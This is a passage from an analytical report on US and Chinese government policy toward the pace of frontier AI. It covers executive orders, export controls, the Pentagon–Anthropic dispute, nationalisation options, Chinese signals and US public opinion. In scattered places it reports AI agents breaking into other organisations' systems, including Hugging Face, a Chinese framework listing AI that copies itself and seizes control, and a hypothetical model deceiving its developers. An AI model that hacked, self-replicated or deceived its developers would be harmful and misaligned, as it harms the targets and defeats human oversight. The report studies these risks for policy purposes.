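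Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) also reports that Trump put China one year behind and thought the risk from AI "not nearly as real" as people in the industry claim. When Douthat asked who would manage the risk, Trump named the Justice Department. He then said that officials had told the head of a major AI company, whom he would not identify, to "get ready to go to jail", and that the person had changed course completely. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, the government can stop an executive quickly without any new law, but only if the president or his officials object.

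On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, at a meeting that Xi Jinping chaired, that "we have to be careful". He said AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" to manage. He then opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. These remarks can be reconciled with what he said in the interview. There he accepted American safeguards that let the United States keep its lead, and in Shenzhen he mainly rejected rules that other countries might impose.

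### Which actions changed the pace

Statements make up much of the record, and they have varied from week to week. The table lists only actions.

| Date | Action | What it requires of companies | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum | Nothing, since the tests are voluntary | Faster, through permits and recruitment |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order | Nothing, and it ends a duty to report | Little |
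| July 2025 | Orders issued with the AI Action Plan | Neutral models, if they sell to agencies | Faster, through data centres |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Nothing | Little, since the main state laws do not limit research |
| 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Anthropic suspended the models for several weeks | Delayed their use but not work on successors |
| June 2026 | Voluntary review of frontier models | Nothing | None, except perhaps a short delay before release |
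| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Controls and audits, without legal force | None |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Nothing | None |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Nothing yet | None |

None of these actions slowed research. Some sped it up, but it is hard to tell by how much, because companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

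The warnings of 2026 had a clearer effect on oversight. In January 2025 the administration abolished safety reporting, and by October 2026 it had a testing scheme, a set of company promises and a task force considering federal oversight. But the timing suggests that officials were responding to hacking. They wrote the June order before the employees' letter, the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay, and the Accord dealt with the kind of break-in that the companies had just disclosed. The Accord only partly meets Amodei's request for independent evaluators, because it does not promise them the same access as employees. It also sets no limit on the rate of progress. Kratsios rejected new international bodies, although Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI.

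The government's language also changed, from criticism of "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025 to "we have to be careful" in November 2026. It could change back just as easily, since Trump went from talk of a "SICK conspiracy" to an accord on audits in about two weeks.

### Who in Washington wants limits

Congress is the only body that could impose permanent national limits, and members of both parties have proposed some. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would stop developers from releasing advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Most of the bills that followed the break-ins of 2026 would also restrict release. Bernie Sanders's proposed pause is the main bill that would slow development itself. On 15 September Sanders and Bannon attended the Pro-Human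 Assembly in Washington, along with Republican and Democratic lawmakers. CBS News nevertheless thought Congress was unlikely to make significant progress, because it had passed so little in 2026.

The next Congress will have many more Democrats, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law limiting the pace of AI would therefore almost certainly need his agreement or a large Republican revolt. The 99–1 vote shows that such a revolt is possible on AI, but senators were then protecting existing state laws. They would find it much harder to vote to slow American companies while China carried on.

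The administration officials who took the danger most seriously have lost influence. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had pressed for the June order, and the Super Intelligence Force was to report to her and Trump. An hour after the *60 Minutes* interview, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace her, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*. Bessent, her ally on the June order, remains in office but opposes a pause.

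### A settled preference or a position that moved

One reading is that the administration has a settled preference for dominance, since its policy barely changed in two years. Trump made dominance official policy three days after taking office and still boasted in Shenzhen of leading the world. Whenever officials proposed something that might bind the companies, he refused it or accepted a weaker version. Even officials who feared the technology, such as Bessent, concluded that the United States must not stop. Biden's record also supports this reading, because he too set out to speed up AI development, even though his party was more willing to regulate.

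The case that the position moved is that Trump has accepted a series of steps towards more oversight: a safety review, promises of outside audits, a sentence about writing those promises into law, and a study of federal oversight. He rejected the May draft but signed a version of it 12 days later. He has also not acted as if winning the race mattered above all else. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to China, which a government trying to keep China as far behind as possible would not do. Trump has no fixed doctrine and treats his own judgement as the guardrail, so he could change course quickly if a warning frightened him personally.

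The second reading fits the evidence on oversight, and the first fits the evidence on pace. Nothing Trump has accepted would slow an intelligence explosion, so his concessions on audits are weak evidence that he would agree to slow one. His own condition would still allow a short delay. If China really is a year behind, a limit that delayed American companies by a few weeks or months would not put the United States in second place. He has not drawn that conclusion, and the warning most likely to reach him, that a rival has begun to automate its research, would make the American lead look smaller.

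## Funding, commandeering or nationalizing AI laboratories

A president who thought the American lead in AI was shrinking might decide that private companies should no longer be in charge of AI development. The government could then fund the companies, direct them or take them over, and use its control to speed up the work or slow it down.

### Why the state might step in

*The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, gives the fullest argument that the US government will step in. He thinks a government project is the least bad option, but he mainly predicts that one will exist by 2027 or 2028. His argument starts from military power. If superintelligence could make the whole American arsenal obsolete, a lead of a few months might decide a war, and the government would treat AI more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

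Aschenbrenner doesn't expect forecasts to persuade officials. He expects them to come round gradually as AI improves, and then quickly after a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, or after they discover that China has penetrated American laboratories. They would then find four faults with private development:

- Companies cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service without the state's help.
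- A chief executive would command something like an army, without the courts, laws and customs that restrain generals.
- Competition would push companies to rush through the intelligence explosion, and ordinary regulation would be too slow to stop them.
- Only a state could defend the country against hostile powers' AI and stop other states from building their own.

The laboratories would then join a national project, working for the government much as defence contractors do.

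In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. It also called for multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest priority for their supplies. Congress has not created the programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, cites the recommendation as a sign of growing support and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

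Events in 2026 partly tested Aschenbrenner's prediction. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and several senior officials were alarmed, but the government responded only with a voluntary accord and a task force. Aschenbrenner could reply that 2027 has not yet begun. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers a different explanation for the limited response. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the state only buys them, because taking over an industry is costly and unnecessary for keeping ahead. This comparison holds if AI is an ordinary industrial technology, but fails if AI gives its owner a decisive lead, which could be used to overthrow a government in a way that a power station could not. Aschenbrenner instead compares AI to nuclear weapons, for which private companies make components but may not possess a finished bomb.

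### What the law allows

Funding is the least coercive of the three options, since an agency can sign a contract with any willing company if Congress has provided the money. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, relies largely on voluntary cooperation. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that scientists can train specialised models and build AI agents that automate research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. The order provided no new money, and the companies' own spending is far larger, so the mission probably does more to spread AI through government science than to advance frontier AI.

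The government can also require companies that handle classified information to have background checks and secure buildings, because they accept those conditions in their contracts. By law, information about nuclear weapons is secret no matter who discovers it, but no equivalent law covers AI research that a company pays for itself. Aschenbrenner wants constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave, which would require the companies' consent or a new law.

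The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a company's consent. It can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

The Defense Production Act gives the president more direct power over companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes its well-established powers from its doubtful ones. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' and demand information, a power that Biden's reporting rules relied on. It may also compel a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is unclear whether the act lets the government demand a product that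 a company doesn't make, and the Supreme Court has become sceptical of sweeping claims based on vague laws.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the allocation power to reserve so much computing capacity for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private but would have little choice about joining. A president could in principle also use the power to slow AI development by directing chips away from frontier training, but would have to show that this promoted national defence.

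All of this depends on Congress keeping the act in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in autumn 2025.

Trump has talked more about owning part of the AI companies than about commanding them. In June 2026 he said that a partnership with them "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Altman had reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes to a public fund (Mint, 2026, *‘Maybe I should do it’*).

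The Trump administration already has stakes in 41 companies, which it acquired without congressional approval (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). A company has to agree to such a deal, but it may not feel free to refuse. Intel's chief executive agreed to give the government about 10% of the company days after Trump called for his resignation. A small shareholding would not let officials set the pace of research, and it would give the government a financial reason to want the company to grow. The "golden share" in U.S. Steel, by contrast, lets the government veto certain decisions. Officials could seek a similar veto over an AI company's large training runs.

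Full nationalisation would almost certainly need a new law. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the authority. The Defense Production Act let the government requisition some property at the time, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and some have promised to investigate the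 White House's ties to the industry. They would be unlikely to give Trump control of AI companies.

### The June order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

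The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department send private letters requiring a licence for activity that it finds may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Trump had also disclaimed mandatory licensing earlier that month.

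Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. It called the weaknesses minor and also found in other companies' models, and said applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

The Commerce Department first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners,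 according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

The government took Anthropic's best models off the market overnight without a new law or a public explanation, but it did not order the company to stop training. The ban could have slowed research only by depriving Anthropic's foreign staff of those models, and 18 days was probably too short for that to matter much. A ban of several months would be a real restraint on any laboratory whose research depends on foreign staff using its own models.

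### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June, officials thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, though the Pentagon had already spent months arguing that they were too strict. Its contract with the company barred the use of the Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

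On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of Anthropic's AI. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if he refused, and to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). As Rozenshtein points out, it is hard to argue that a product is both a danger to the military and so essential that the government must compel its supply. When Anthropic held out, the administration apparently dropped the threat to use the act, Lawfare reported. Hegseth instead announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company, while Trump banned its products across the government. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days later.

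He relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one law and blocked both bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

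The main legal difference was intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, while the appeals court read the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only a reasonable belief that a risk exists. As evidence, the court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

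The dispute continues. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a member of the Super Intelligence Force, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

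Excluding one of the country's leading laboratories would be a strange way for the security establishment to begin Aschenbrenner's project. The designation didn't give Hegseth control of Anthropic's research. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still went public. The dispute is better evidence of what a government customer would want from AI than of a move towards such a project. In a court filing reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warned that companies would be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked.

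### Whether one project would be faster or slower

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined a merger of all Western laboratories in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end racing between Western companies. The government would have only one laboratory to inspect, and that laboratory could pause without losing ground to a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner also sees an advantage in being able to pause, because he wants the United States to "spend some of our lead" on safety if necessary. Competing companies could do that only by agreement.

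In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a merger of four American companies racing one Chinese developer would reduce the number of teams from five to two. With maximum enmity and the capability range used earlier, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67.2% to 41.7% if every team knows the others' capabilities. But the calculation assumes that the American companies fear each other's victory as much as China's. They probably fear China's more, so a merger would end only the milder rivalries among the American companies, and the more dangerous one with China would remain.

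Forethought was unsure whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse, but tentatively opposed one, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a US national project and under today's light regulation. They think a national project would lower the risk of misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgements, but they give little support to the idea that state control would in itself make AI development more careful.

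State control could also speed up development. Aschenbrenner's project would use every available chip and receive trillions of dollars from Congress to beat China. It would be secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to see warning signs. In 2026 the public learned about misbehaving agents because companies disclosed the incidents and let some independent researchers in. During the Manhattan Project, even the vice president did not know about the bomb. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to be involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, but the few legislators with clearance would still judge it largely on what its managers told them.

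A common objection is that the government lacks the staff to run an AI laboratory. Federal salaries are a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn, and many researchers might resign rather than work under military secrecy. Aschenbrenner admits that he is "not confident" that a government project would be competent. He recalls that the early American uranium programme gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of delay. He proposes leaving researchers in their companies and contracting with those companies, much as the Manhattan Project relied on universities and industrial firms. That would solve the pay problem, but moving several hundred people to a secure site and combining rival laboratories' systems would probably slow research for months before producing any gain.

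A lack of expert staff matters less if a government wants to slow or stop AI development, because officials need far less expertise to stop a training run than to design one. But they would need experts to decide when it was safe to resume, and many of the best-informed people would be the researchers whose work they had halted.

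## China's signals on racing and restraint

The Chinese government could take control of its AI companies more easily than the American government could. Chinese companies already need official approval before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and the Communist Party can discipline their executives without a court ruling or a vote. Whether China slowed down after a warning of an intelligence explosion would therefore depend mostly on what its leaders believed and wanted. Outsiders have to infer this from statements by people with very different levels of authority, whom foreign news reports often refer to collectively as "Beijing".

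| Signal | Who produces it | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches and party plans | Xi Jinping and the top leadership | Priorities that officials and companies have to follow | What leaders privately expect from AI |
| Spending, rules and permits | Central and local government | What the state will pay for or give up | Its reasons |
| Ministry statements | Spokespeople reacting to events | How the government wants foreigners to see a dispute | Long-term plans |
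| State newspapers and scholars | Editors and academics | Which opinions officials tolerate | What leaders will decide |

### Chips, money and open models

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the party, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that AI would lead a new industrial revolution and that China should concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so that its AI ran on technology it controlled. Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) points out that Xi did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the expert who briefed the session, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, expects AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens, according to Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Three months after the session, Zheng spoke publicly about systems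 that refine their own behaviour in a loop. The party did not publish his briefing, but China's leaders have probably heard some version of the case for self-improving AI.

China's drive for self-reliance in chips is weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in government discussed an intelligence explosion, and American export controls gave it a further reason. The policy still matters because a shortage of chips would be the main constraint on China if its leaders later decided to race.

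The state's investments also include 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third national chip fund in 2024 and 60 billion yuan for an AI fund in 2025. American companies spend several times as much on data centres in a single year. In July 2026 the analyst Poe Zhao said the United States still had a clear lead in advanced chips, frontier computing and the most expensive models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

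China's largest AI programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in industry, farming, healthcare, education, transport and public services (The Nation Thailand, *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support*, 2026). In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It set no comparable target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

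Officials have also encouraged companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. This wins foreign users and may make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology, but it also lets China's competitors use the same advances. A government would be unlikely to encourage this if it expected the best model to give its owner a decisive lead.

### Adoption or superintelligence

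Kyle Chan concludes from policies like these that the Chinese government is not racing to AGI. He gives three reasons. Chinese technologists are less sure than American ones that current methods will lead to AGI soon. Officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits come from using it well. Few people in China think that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage. At a conference in Beijing, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better.

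The last reason matters most to how China would respond to a warning. A government that expects to catch up can stay calm when a rival pulls ahead. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an intelligence explosion would make catching up impossible, they would lose that reason for not racing.

Kyle Chan names three actions that would suggest China is racing: importing as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, putting the country's computing power under central control, and closing off the best models. In February 2026 he saw none of them. China was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect its own chipmakers, and there was no sign that the state was taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba.

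The third indicator changed within months. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which summarises the report, adds that the limits could cover open models and unreleased ones. Officials were also considering a stricter review before release, which could force laboratories to postpone a launch, according to Huang and Li in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*. Ten days later, however, Xi publicly praised open-source AI, and laboratory leaders at the same conference reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Even if officials adopt the limits, their reason may be fear of theft or misuse.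 A ban on exporting models would show that China considered them valuable, but would not by itself speed up Chinese research.

Other analysts think that the official texts show more interest in AGI than Kyle Chan allows. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces that interest to the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on "general artificial intelligence". Much of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese term can mean either AGI or simply AI that is useful for many tasks. A *People's Daily* article in 2023 leaned towards the second meaning. Qian argues that officials can no longer mean only that, because the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a goal to "explore pathways" towards AGI and discusses general-purpose models separately. But the goal does not appear in the plan's summary, and she describes the government as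 "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organised its policy around it.

Adoption and AGI are not necessarily separate aims. Many leading Chinese researchers think that AI will reach human-level intelligence only by acting in the physical world, where a model would control a robot and improve itself by learning from the results. On this theory, putting AI into factories is a step towards AGI, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one city's large-scale deployment in those terms. The theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it. The theory also makes an intelligence explosion look less likely. Developers can copy software in seconds, but robots take time to build and to gather experience, so each round of improvement would be slow. Chinese officials who accept the theory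 may sincerely think that American warnings of a sudden software explosion are mistaken.

China could start an intelligence explosion without its leaders ever having decided to race, through companies doing what American companies do for commercial reasons. The Chinese company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and called the work a "self-evolving closed loop". According to Qian, neither called this recursive self-improvement, though most technical readers would. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said openly that AI will surpass people and improve itself.

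### Xi on human control

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It called for risk testing, different levels of oversight for different risks, and shared information about threats, but it did not propose a limit on capabilities.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Full text*, 2026). The speech was partly for foreign governments, since Xi was launching a Shanghai-based international AI organisation with 29 founding members and wanted developing countries to join. But he had asked the Politburo for the same monitoring, warning and response systems in April 2025, which makes it less likely that he raised safety only to impress foreigners.

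What he means by control is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. She notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean politically obedient, secure from hackers or domestically made. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech used a broad definition that included preserving human judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says Chinese officials treated frontier AI safety as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and have given it more attention as those models approach the frontier. She cannot tell whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

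Some Chinese officials have considered the kind of danger that Paul Christiano describes. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework that lists, among future risks, AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. Companies do not have to follow the framework.

In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and he did not suggest slowing down. Most Chinese safety measures are consistent with this, because they control how companies use AI and do not limit the pace of research. The rules on human-like AI services, which took effect two days before the speech, are typical. The draft version required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, discourage emotional dependence and have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. The rules show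 that officials will quickly restrict popular products that they think are bad for society, but they do not affect a laboratory that uses AI to design its next model.

Developers' promises bear more directly on the research. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined Western companies in pledging not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep within set limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour, but did not name a capability level at which they would stop. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested models for uncontrolled AI research. These are encouraging signs of expertise, but the promises are voluntary, and nobody outside the companies can check whether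 they affect decisions.

Chinese scientists can also argue publicly for slowing down. In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should come first. China Daily published the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", and noted that his views were not necessarily its own. Because China censors heavily, the interview's publication shows that restraint is an acceptable opinion there, but it does not show that leaders share it.

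Xi repeated his message to Trump twice. At the White House in September, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that their competition should be a "race of catching up with one another" rather than a fight that one side wins. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

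Trump claimed before the September meeting that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". His claim misrepresents Xi's tone, but neither leader publicly proposed a limit on development.

### How a trailing power reads a proposal to slow down

In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Many news reports said that Beijing had dismissed his plan as a Cold War tactic, but that criticism came from an editorial in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

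Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and he called for open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The ministry treated a company executive's essay as American policy, although Trump rejected it.

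The timing also made the proposal look hostile. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying the abilities of American models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei admitted he needed China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked more neutrally what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

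Their complaint has some substance, because limits that sound equal can have very different effects on the country that is behind. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, roughly the lead Trump claims, and both countries now advance at the same speed. The gap in the table is measured in months of progress at today's pace.

| Arrangement | When China reaches today's American level | Gap after two years |
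|---|---|---|
| No limits | 12 months | 12 months |
| Both stop now | Never | 12 months |
| Both advance at half speed | 24 months | 12 months |
| Both may advance up to today's American level | 12 months | None |
| The United States advances at half speed, and chip controls cut China to a quarter | 48 months | 18 months |
| Only the United States slows to half speed | 12 months | None |

China would not gain on the United States if both countries stopped developing AI, and it would fall further behind under a joint slowdown with strict chip controls. A common ceiling on AI capabilities would let it catch up. Its leaders might therefore reject such a slowdown but accept a ceiling, though American officials would probably resist a ceiling for the same reason.

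In 1963, a year before its first nuclear test, China denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. In September 1996, two months after its last test, it signed a ban on all nuclear tests. China might likewise accept limits on AI once it has closed most of the gap. The timing is less reassuring, since the two decisions were 33 years apart.

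### Would China race whatever happened?

American opponents of a pause usually say that China would carry on regardless. No Chinese ministry has offered to slow down, and security officials' main stated fear is other people's AI. On the day Amodei published his essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security. He warned that some countries could now find software flaws on a large scale and attack China's infrastructure.

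The closest thing to a test of China's response was the news in 2026 of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese officials feared that the United States would use the model against China, according to Reuters. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, responded by calling for a Chinese equivalent. His opinion is not government policy, but no official is known to have concluded that Chinese laboratories should slow down instead. This warning was about a foreign weapon, and warnings of that kind are the most likely to make a government speed up.

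China's willingness to accept a joint limit on AI development is still untested, because no American government has publicly offered one. Before Xi arrived in September, Trump ruled out negotiating limits. The absence of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse one.

The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing control is evidence against the claim, and its record shows that it will accept economic losses to keep control. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. They then spent about two years tightening rules on technology companies. A lab with a self-improving AI would worry the party more than Ant did, because the AI might disobey its makers and the makers might become too powerful for the party to control. Ruben Gallego made a similar point at the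 Senate hearing on rogue agents.

But the party has also relaxed its rules to help companies compete. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, regulators published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, asked companies only to improve accuracy and exempted the research and development of AI that they did not offer to the public, though officials still controlled what chatbots told the public.

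A government that is mainly afraid of losing control would probably respond to a warning by tightening control of its laboratories. It could merge them, place officials in them or restrict what they publish. Whether it then slowed them down or pushed them to race would depend on how close leaders thought the United States was. If Chinese scientists told the Politburo that a Chinese model was deceiving its developers, a pause would fit the party's habits. If the intelligence services reported that an American company had automated its research, leaders would have a strong reason to speed up, and they might see American talk of pacing as cover for pressing ahead. They also have little reason to trust a warning from Amodei, who wants to keep China behind, and more reason to trust one from a scientist such as Zheng.

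### What outsiders cannot know

Foreigners see only summaries of Politburo study sessions, so they do not know whether anyone has told Xi how an intelligence explosion might work or whether he believed it. The American official who described growing Chinese concern did not say how he knew. China could also have a secret AGI programme, though Kyle Chan doubts it, partly because officials who wanted to hide their interest in AGI would probably stop Chinese companies from talking about it. His argument is sensible about the past, but it cannot rule out a recent decision to start one.

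Chip purchases and new data centres would reveal a large national effort, but the use of AI inside existing laboratories is much harder to see. METR has examined some of Anthropic's evidence, but there is no comparable outside check on any Chinese laboratory. Qian warns that Chinese companies can pursue self-improving AI without using American terms for it, so monitoring what they say may not help either. American analysts could therefore miss an intelligence explosion in China while it was happening, or mistake an ordinary project to automate coding for one.

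## Public opinion as pressure to slow down

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast, and their leaders, unlike China's, have to win elections. If pressure at home ever made a government slow down, that pressure would probably start with this majority.

### The majority before and after the break-ins

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of American adults taken on 17–23 February, months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In the survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. When the polling firm YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist* on 9–11 May, 71% said too fast.

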